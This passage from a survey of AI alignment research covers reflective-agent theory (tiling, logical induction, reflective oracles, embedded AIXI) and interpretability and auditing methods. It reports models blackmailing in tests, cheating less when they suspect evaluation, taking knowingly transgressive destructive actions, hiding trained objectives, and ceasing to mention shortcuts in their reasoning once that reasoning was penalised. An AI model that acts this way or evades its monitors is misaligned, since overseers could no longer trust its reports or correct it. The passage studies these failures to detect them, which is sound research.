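The same problem affects other models of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they allow sentences that refer to themselves. Some of these logics assume that whatever an agent knows is true, an assumption of the form □φ → φ. According to the paper, most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of the affected logics. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

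### Partial escapes

LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent as *tiling* if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. A first approach is to give each agent a stronger theory than its successor. Adding to a theory T the assumption that everything T proves is true gives a stronger theory, which an agent can use to justify trusting a successor that reasons with T. An agent with ten layers of this assumption can build a successor with nine, so the sequence ends after ten generations. Starting with infinitely many layers doesn't remove the limit. The layers are then counted with ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity, and each successor must have a smaller ordinal than its parent. Every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

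The agent can also prove fewer theorems with each layer it loses. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player eventually wins from any particular starting height, but it cannot prove this for all heights at once. That proof becomes possible with the added assumption that ordinary arithmetic's proofs are correct.

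Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted successors to be as strong as their parents, so they considered an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each proves that the next is consistent. The simplest version is inconsistent. T₀ can prove that raising every index by one turns any T₀ proof into a T₁ proof, so by proving T₁ consistent it also proves its own consistency.

They repaired the chain by adding a condition: Tₙ justifies trusting Tₙ₊₁ only if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. This can be checked for any given n, and mathematicians expect it to hold for every n, in which case the chain never breaks. But T₀ cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, so it can no longer raise all the indices. T₀ can, however, prove that if the condition always held, T₀ would be inconsistent. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and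 so that set theory contains a contradiction. The agent can trust its successors, but only by accepting this conclusion, which is almost certainly false.

Their other solution, *parametric polymorphism*, adds an unknown whole number κ to the theory. If κ is above zero, then whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. When a successor proves that a plan is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for κ − 1. The designers, who stand outside the system, can make κ as large as they like, so the chain of successors can be as long as they need. But the agent never knows whether κ has reached zero, and it is unclear what κ would mean to an agent or what it would be like to believe such a theory. Both solutions show that the obstacle can be overcome in principle, but neither is a plausible way for a real agent to think.

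Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) takes a different approach, adding to arithmetic a notion of what a reasoner may assert. This works fairly easily if the successor may think but not act, for instance because the designers restrict which parts of its code the machine may rewrite. Weaver writes that the problem becomes much harder if the successor may also act.

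Keeping part of the system fixed may be the practical answer. A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, Abram Demski's call for help with research on tiling, asks whether designers could hold the learning algorithm fixed and let only what it learns become powerful. The Löbian obstacle would then matter mainly for systems that improve themselves without limit. Nada Amin of Harvard University proposes in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that every change a system makes to itself should carry a proof. Amin expects progress in program verification and language models to make this more feasible. If the system cannot alter the program that checks the proofs, people can vouch for the checker from outside. However, the checker then never improves, and the proofs cover only properties that someone has stated formally.

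Bill Hibbard had raised a broader doubt in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that to prove anything about the world, an agent must assume probabilities for its environment and for the reliability of its own memory. Because these assumptions are arbitrary, the proofs are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This seems right for a claim such as "this plan will harm nobody", but it has less force for a claim about code, such as whether a program ever calls a certain function.

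### A market in mathematical claims

Real agents cannot prove most of what they rely on. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone may know exactly how the machine is built and still be unable to work out where the ball will land. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this *logical uncertainty*, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs.

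In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *logical induction*, a theory of uncertain beliefs about mathematical claims. It treats these beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30 per cent. A separate process keeps proving theorems, which gradually settles the bets. Traders are computer programs that buy and sell according to any rule they can calculate efficiently. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader can exploit.

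Suppose a market trades shares in a long list of claims that certain very distant digits of π are 7, and each share pays $1 if its claim is true. Nobody has yet had time to compute these digits, but about one in ten should be a 7. If the market priced every claim at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share in each and earn 20 cents per claim on average. It could do this forever without risking much at once, so the price must settle near 10 cents until somebody computes the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that prevents all efficient traders from exploiting the market in this way. It brings in more traders over time and sets prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing.

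Traders can also bet on future prices. If a claim's price were predictably going to rise, a trader could buy now and sell later, so its current price must already reflect the rise. This leads to a kind of self-trust. Roughly, and in the long run,

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

If the market learns only that it will later give a claim a probability of more than 90 per cent, it should give the claim at least 90 per cent now. It then defers to reasoning it has not yet done, as Vingean reflection requires. Löb's theorem does not interfere because the market never assumes that its later beliefs are certain to be true. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. However, Soares and Fallenstein report that many related obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics.

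A *heuristic estimator* is a procedure that estimates a quantity from the arguments it has seen and revises the estimate when it sees more. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that such an estimator may also be able to trust itself. If it learns that a good argument exists for a quantity being large, it could raise its estimate without seeing that argument. The paper presents this as plausible, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but does not prove it.

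Logical induction gives an agent beliefs but no method for choosing actions. Demski and colleagues explain two difficulties in using it to make decisions. First, the market prices that serve as the agent's probabilities can be almost anything early on, which is a problem for decision theories based on what an agent would have committed to at the start. Second, the market prices only finitely many claims at any time. If it prices 1,000 claims today, a sentence that lists all 1,000 prices will be far longer than any of those claims, so the agent cannot assign a probability to its own state of belief. An agent that plans for what it may come to believe needs such probabilities. Sam Eisenstat has proposed an unpublished modification that supplies them, but Demski and colleagues can only conjecture which further conditions would make the theory fit for decisions.

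### Agents with no wish to change

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preference instead of proof. An agent trusts its later self if it would not choose to modify it, and a property tiles if agents that have it are not motivated to change it. This definition of trust can also apply to an AI system's attitude toward people, since a corrigible system would be content to leave its operators' decisions alone.

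Many ways of making decisions fail this test. Suppose a being that predicts agents perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks an agent for $10. On tails it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being an agent that would pay is worth an expected 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After the coin lands on heads, paying only loses $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. If it could foresee this, it would rewrite itself beforehand to pay. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends whatever the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance, so an agent that follows it pays without having to rewrite itself.

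In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the outset. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its success depends only on what it does and not on how it thinks. Any policy that includes self-modification leads to the same outward behaviour as some policy without it, so the self-modifying policy cannot be better. But an agent that settles every decision in one enormous calculation never has to trust a later self, so the theorem avoids the Vingean principle instead of satisfying it.

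In another version, the agent chooses one action at a time. This is more realistic, but the agent may fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that twice chooses between a green and a red button, with its memory of the first choice erased. Green both times pays $10, red both times pays $5, and a mixture pays nothing. If the agent expects its other self to choose red, it chooses red too. The theorem for this version assumes that such failures don't occur. It also assumes that each self-modification changes only one decision, and that the agent never underestimates how good its best future choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare the last assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

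An undated note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes this assumption. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choices by at most ε, it can prefer a self-modification by at most ε. To tile in the long run, it must therefore learn to judge those choices accurately, but the note does not show that it will.

### A machine that does the opposite of its prediction

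An agent among others like itself has to predict what they will do while they predict what it will do. If two such agents simulate each other, neither simulation ever ends. A prediction can also make itself false. If a machine is given a prediction of whether it is more likely to output A or B, and then outputs the one predicted to be less likely, no definite prediction can be correct.

Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano solved this problem in 2015 with *reflective oracles*. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does machine M output A with probability greater than p?", even if M can consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p. When the contrary machine consults the oracle about whether it outputs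 A with probability greater than ½, the oracle answers yes half the time. The machine then outputs A with probability exactly ½, so the random answer is consistent with what the machine does.

The oracle also has to deal with programs that never finish. If M outputs A 30 per cent of the time, outputs B 20 per cent of the time and otherwise runs for ever, the oracle may divide the missing 50 per cent as it likes. It must then answer every question about M as if A had one particular probability between 0.3 and 0.8. In general,

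P(M outputs A) ≤ q(A) ≤ 1 − P(M outputs something else)

where q(A) is the probability on which the oracle bases its answers. Two players who would otherwise simulate each other for ever can ask the oracle instead. They can find any probability as precisely as they want by asking whether it is above ½, then above ¼ or ¾, and so on.

### The grain of truth

Reflective oracles helped settle a question in game theory that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. If a player starts with a probability for each strategy an opponent might use, and updates on what happens, the player will learn to predict the opponent as long as the true strategy's starting probability was above zero. That starting probability is called the *grain of truth*. It can be very small, because the total error in the player's predictions grows only with the logarithm of one over the grain. The error is therefore only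 about one and a half times as large for a grain of one in a billion as for one in a million.

It is difficult to find a set of strategies that contains the best reply to any reasonable beliefs about the set. If player 1's best strategy is missing from the set that player 2 considers, we can add it. But that changes player 2's beliefs, and player 2 may then have a new best strategy that player 1 had not considered. Kalai and Lehrer's example avoids this problem by using a very small set. Each player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates until some chosen round, or until somebody defects, and defects from then on. A player who expects the other to defect first in round 10 does best to defect in round 9, and that strategy is also in the set.

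*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) constructs a much larger set. The set contains every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle can compute, including all ordinary computable strategies and the best replies to reasonable beliefs about the set. Earlier theorems had seemed to rule out such a set. One of them applies only if every randomised strategy has a deterministic counterpart whose moves it makes reasonably often, and strategies that use the oracle's random answers don't meet this condition.

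If the players know the rules of a repeated game, they eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. Players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time, although they are not designed to randomise.

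Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who do not know the game, or even that other players exist. Such a player picks a hypothesis about the world at random, in proportion to its current probability, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. A player using this method, called *Thompson sampling*, explores more than one that maximises expected reward. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is nearly the best reply approaches 1 over time.

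These strategies are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce guesses that get arbitrarily close to the right answer but has no way to determine how close they are. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. This assumption is crucial because the random answers are consistent only if everyone receives them from the same source. Wyeth and colleagues speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

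### AIXI as part of its own world

The best-known mathematical model of a perfect learning agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses actions that maximise its expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who affects the game only by pressing buttons. A real AI system is *embedded*, meaning that it runs on a computer that is part of the world it reasons about, and events in that world can alter it. AIXI is also harder to compute than any environment it considers, so none of its hypotheses can include itself or another AIXI.

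An obvious remedy is to have the agent predict its own actions and everything else as one long sequence. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even in a very simple world, where the reward is always 1 after action 1 and 0 after action 0. For some sequences of actions, the agent's predictions never converge to this rule. If its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent does learn the rule, as well as every other deterministic world. The sequences that cause the failure are worst cases that the agent might never choose itself, so it has not been proved to fail in practice.

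Reflective oracles offer a better remedy. *Reflective AIXI* considers environments that can consult the oracle, including those that contain agents like itself. It is also limit-computable, so a program could in principle approximate it.

*Self-AIXI* predicts its own future behaviour instead of planning it, and chooses the action that would be best now if its predicted self made all the later choices. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed this in 2023, but they had to assume that the agent's actual policy was among those it considered possible. Wyeth and colleagues construct a set of policies for which this assumption holds, so the agent's beliefs about itself can be consistent. They find a shared oracle much easier to accept here, since only one agent uses it.

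*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to groups of agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include itself, and uses a new kind of predictor in place of reflective oracles. Simpler universes get more weight, and two copies of one program take less space to describe than two unrelated programs, so each agent expects others to resemble it to some extent. Its own decision is therefore evidence about what similar agents will do.

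This changes the prisoner's dilemma. Say that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If the agent thinks that the other will make the same choice with probability p, the expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3p

defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

The agent cooperates if p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Under standard game theory, a player should defect even against an exact copy of itself, because its choice does not cause the copy's. Meulemans and colleagues regard cooperation between similar agents as an advantage, which it may well be in negotiations. But it would be undesirable if an operator had assigned one copy of a model to report another's misbehaviour.

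Both AIXI and its embedded relatives have unlimited computing time. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, because it leaves unclear how the agent would treat recursive self-improvement. A real system might rewrite itself to reason faster or to find proofs it could not find before. An agent with unlimited computing time gains nothing from either, and it cannot build a successor that reasons better than it does. Reflective oracles therefore explain how equally capable agents can reason about one another, but not how an agent can reason about a more capable one, which is the Vingean problem.

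### Whether the theory will apply

Daniel Dewey made the most detailed case against this kind of research in 2017, when he led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project. He agreed that AIXI and the standard decision theories were unsatisfactory, and that serious design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build safe advanced AI, even if they had little else to rely on, and about 10 per cent after allowing for other research.

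Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a working AI system, though AIXI and its relatives had been available for years. If advanced AI arrived soon, it would probably resemble existing machine learning systems, which researchers had found very hard to describe in terms of such axioms. Few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five of the papers, and they generally saw little potential in them for reducing risk. Dewey thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, much as Christiano had suggested.

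Nate Soares replied for MIRI that the theory was meant to help avoid early design choices that look minor but are very hard to undo later, not to produce a system that was literally proved safe. His example was the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of a string in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which was still a major source of security flaws decades later. He thought AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Shannon, Turing and Bayes, whose theories helped engineers judge which tools suited a problem and whether they were making progress.

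The examples show that basic theory can be valuable, but they come from theories that succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how likely this one was to succeed. Dewey accepted part of the point and favoured continuing some of the work, because few others would fund it and even a 10 per cent chance was worth pursuing. The systems built since have so far fitted his expectations better than MIRI's. Developers train language models on human text and human judgments, and these models do not check a proof before they act. It is unclear whether those methods will be enough for much more capable systems, and Dewey was also unsure.

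### The programme by 2026

Research on reflective agents continues, but it no longer centres on MIRI. Demski announced in 2024 that he was leaving the institute and looking for funding, and he gave a series of lectures on tiling agents the following year. LessWrong also lists a small tiling result by James Payor from 2025. Cole Wyeth, at the University of Waterloo, works on embedded versions of AIXI with Hutter, who is at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. Meulemans and most of his co-authors work at Google.

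Research on reflective agents has moved from agents that prove their actions safe towards agents that predict themselves and one another, which brings it somewhat closer to existing systems. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a language model used as an agent also predicts both its observations and its actions, so their idealised agents may serve as a theoretical model of it. But a language model has limited computation and learned, often mistaken beliefs about itself, while the strongest theorems describe agents with unlimited computation or nearly perfect self-knowledge. Demski and colleagues write that tiling theorems "have a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice, and they expect even the next results they hope for to be "woefully unrealistic".

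## Interpretability: reading what a trained system computes

Interpretability researchers examine the internals of a trained network to work out what it represents and computes, whereas theories of reflective agents describe how an ideal reasoner would judge itself and its successors. Researchers study the internals because a system's behaviour often does not show why it acts as it does. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes the aim as understanding whether a model arrives at its outputs "for the right reason".

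Suppose two models take a test like the one in which Claude 4 blackmailed its supervisor, and neither makes a threat. One refrains because it rejects blackmail, and the other because it suspects a test. Their recorded behaviour is identical, but only the first model's behaviour is good evidence of how it would act in a real case. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers goals from behaviour, would not distinguish them either.

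Some models behave differently when they think someone is measuring them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line about a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 per cent). This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

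### Finding concepts in the numbers

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of the network, every token has an *activation*, a list of often thousands of numbers. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that looks for one concept in these numbers. Researchers collect activations h from examples they have labelled, such as secure and insecure code, and choose the weights w and the constant b so that

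P(insecure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

matches the labels as well as possible. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far an activation points that way.

Developers could monitor a model as it works by using a probe to read its activations. Anthropic sees two advantages over having a weaker model read the code that the monitored model writes. The activations reflect the monitored model's reasoning, and that model cannot easily control them. The main risk is that the probe may miss real harm because developers may have only artificial examples to train it on. Even when a probe finds information in the activations, the model may not be using it.

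Probes find only the concepts that researchers thought to label. To discover others, researchers could examine the individual numbers, or units, but one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network needs more concepts than it has units, so it gives each concept a direction instead of a unit of its own. With two units, it could represent three concepts like this:

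cheese = (1, 0), trains = (−0.5, 0.87), grief = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first unit is involved in all three concepts, so it is hard to interpret by itself. When a text is only about cheese, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring negative values leaves just cheese. When a text is about cheese and trains, the values are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the right concepts still show up, but more weakly. The arrangement therefore works well as long as few concepts occur together.

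A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It describes each activation as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by a strength fᵢ that cannot be negative:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

There are usually many more directions than units. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises using many directions at once. For instance, the activation (1, 0) equals cheese at strength 1, but it also equals cheese at strength 2 plus trains and grief at strength 1 each. Both are exact, but the second has a penalty of 4λ instead of λ, so training favours the first.

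Researchers call each learned direction a *feature*. People or other models name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, lists features such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion". These names are interpretations and may be wrong. Sparse autoencoders also miss some concepts, and it is hard to predict which.

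### Tracing and testing a computation

An *attribution graph* shows how features influence one another on a particular prompt. Researchers replace parts of the network with sparse features, estimate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and to the next word, and discard the weak links. If a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph might have an arrow from a Dallas feature to a Texas feature, and arrows from Texas and "capital" to "Austin". That would suggest that the model first identified the state, rather than just recalling a memorised sentence. But the graph describes a simplified copy of the network, so it is only a hypothesis about how the real one works.

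Researchers test such a hypothesis by *steering*, which means changing the activations while the model runs. If they replace the Texas feature with a California feature and the answer becomes "Sacramento", the Texas feature plays the role they thought it did.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues carried out a test of this kind in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Their tool describes activations in sentences instead of features. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for reconstructing the original activation closely. The trained tools account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations. Nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers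 first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far.

Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Jack Lindsey and colleagues had already found that a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, represents possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it starts the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore examined the activation at the line break, and the verbaliser's text repeatedly mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending.

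They then edited that text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a direction from rabbit to mouse. The researchers added it to the model's activation at the line break only:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α is the strength of the change. When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. One version read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

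This is good evidence that the model had planned its rhyme by the line break and that the plan affected what it wrote. However, steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". The verbaliser had also produced a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such details are often false even when the general theme is right, so they look for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

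The tool has also helped researchers trace an ordinary fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The verbaliser's text suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

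### Auditing games

Something a model has learned to hide is harder to find. In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model with a secret flaw, and other teams try to discover it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide this objective. The model had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and the auditors had to find the single objective behind them.

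Three of the four teams succeeded. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and used sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only converse with the model. This suggests that deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed.

People cannot play the same game twice, so researchers have since used AI investigators. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Trenton Bricken and colleagues report that an investigator with chat, data search and interpretability tools won Marks's game 13 per cent of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, but when the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and data search were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing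 the investigator, so the results may be too favourable.

Real auditors might not find any revealing training data, so Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version of the game in which investigators have no access to the training data. Investigators with the verbaliser found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Those without it succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

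### When simpler methods do as well

A single game may suit a particular tool. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested tools on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, from example conversations or from documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

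| Investigator's tools | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write many user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus starting many of the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only prompts. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Steering towards honesty did harm because models reported faults they did not have, and the investigator then followed false leads.

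In the three best tools, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts, so the comparison was not simply between prompts and internals. Without that help, the same prompting methods did no better than ordinary chat. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the investigator sometimes failed to use good evidence. In one case, the model's hidden behavior was writing programs that just returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior.

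Sparse autoencoders helped in some cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation but revealed this only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the investigator discovered the scepticism in one of 16 attempts with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with the better prompting tools. On the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

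Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested instead whether these tools help to explain behaviour. They collected unexpected behaviours and measured how often each occurred before and after an edit to the prompt. One model, for example, made a programming error because two parameters had misleading names, so renaming them should prevent the error. Claude Opus 4.8 read each transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some copies could also use a sparse autoencoder, a verbaliser or a similar tool that answers questions about activations. None of these copies predicted better than those that only read the transcript.

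The tools usually identified the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. Most of the behaviours were simple, and their likely causes were often visible in the transcript, so the tools had little chance to reveal anything new. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them experimentally.

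### Interpretability before release

Anthropic uses interpretability in its safety assessments of new models, partly to find out whether they recognise tests. In their study of shutdown requests, Biyani and colleagues could only estimate how much each transcript looked like a test. A verbaliser can provide evidence about the tested model. Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected a test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 16 per cent in a test of destructive actions during programming, although the model never mentioned a suspicion there, and below 1 per cent in real conversations. Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, but making the tests more realistic lowered them, as it should if they measure suspicion.

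The tools can also help distinguish a mistake from deliberate overreach. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. If so, explaining the rules more clearly may not be enough to prevent such actions.

For Mythos 5.2, an AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and another model scored them. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the scorer judged that Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that this figure does not show how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. The figure also depends on a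 kind of causal judgement that Karvonen and colleagues found these tools did not improve.

A more direct test is to suppress the internal signs of suspicion and see whether the model acts differently. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic used this method when it assessed an earlier Mythos model.

### Written reasoning as a second window

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. People can read it without special tools, and it helped Google DeepMind explain why Gemini ignored a shutdown notice. But the chain of thought may leave out what influenced the model's answer, and training can make this worse.

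*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from 11 to about 46.

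The run was small and was not part of training any model that Google released. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts in the first run.

Suppose honest work earns 6 points and a shortcut earns 10, with a penalty of 8 if the grader notices the shortcut.

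| | Grader notices every shortcut | Grader notices only shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 6 | 6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 2 | 10 |

Training favours honest work in the first column, but in the second it favours taking the shortcut and not disclosing it. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone, because training reinforces whichever behaviour scores best.

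Dragan and Popa cite the incident to show why Google does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Probes could fail in the same way. If developers trained a model to lower a probe's score for insecure code, the model might learn to represent such code differently and continue to write it. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some signals out of training and use them only to check the model.

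Even without such a penalty, a model may be able to control what its reasoning reveals. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its written reasoning than any other current model, according to a benchmark created after Google released the model. The benchmark measures an ability, so a high score does not mean that the model hides anything.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Researchers disagree about how much of a network they can hope to understand. Ambitious researchers want to decode its learned algorithms thoroughly enough to predict what it will do in untested situations. Pragmatists choose a specific task, such as detecting deception, and use whatever method works best.

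Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, announced in late 2025 that it had moved from the first approach to the second. Earlier that year, it had found that ordinary linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. The results of Sheshadri and Karvonen also support the pragmatic view, as does another experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour. Their predictions improved even on kinds of prompt that the training had not covered, and the method did not require decoding the models' internals.

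Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious approach the same month, arguing that real understanding of how a network works is more likely to hold up in new situations. Gao and colleagues had trained small networks with almost all connections set to zero, and could trace how these networks performed simple tasks. The rhyme experiment also shows that researchers can find and change part of a computation in a very large model, though the experiment covered one word choice and the intervention often failed.

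Supporters of the ambitious approach can also point out that auditing games use flaws that researchers planted. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the narrow training used to plant a flaw changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, while a flaw that emerged during ordinary training might be more diffuse. A probe for deception would also not find a problem nobody had thought to look for.

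Whether a partial tool is enough depends partly on what people need to know. Such a tool can reveal a particular flaw, which developers can then confirm by experiment. Showing that no serious flaw remains is much harder. In *AuditBench*, even the best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42 per cent of attempts, so finding nothing would have been weak evidence that a model was safe. A full explanation of the network could in principle rule out serious flaws, but researchers have not yet produced one for a large language model.

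## How the programmes depend on one another

Each programme leaves a gap that another has to fill.

| Programme | What people supply | What the machine optimises or predicts | What the programme cannot provide itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | A record of their behaviour | The reward that explains the record | A correct model of human mistakes, and a remedy if the reward is wrong |
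| Assistance games | Actions and answers during a shared task | The person's reward, which the machine has to learn | A sound rule for learning about that reward |
| Imitation agents | Demonstrations | What the person would do | A trustworthy person to copy, and a way to surpass them |
| Approval-directed agents | Ratings of actions | The rating an action would get on reflection | An overseer who can judge the action |
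| Amplification | Answers to small questions, and ways to split large ones | The answer of a person working with several models | A safe model to start from |
| Debate | Verdicts | Success in persuading the judge | A judge who can follow the decisive point |
| Corrigible agents | A means of stopping or correcting the agent | A task, as long as nobody intervenes | A worthwhile task, and successors that also accept correction |
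| Reflective agents | Standards of sound reasoning | Its own behaviour and that of other agents | Goals worth preserving |
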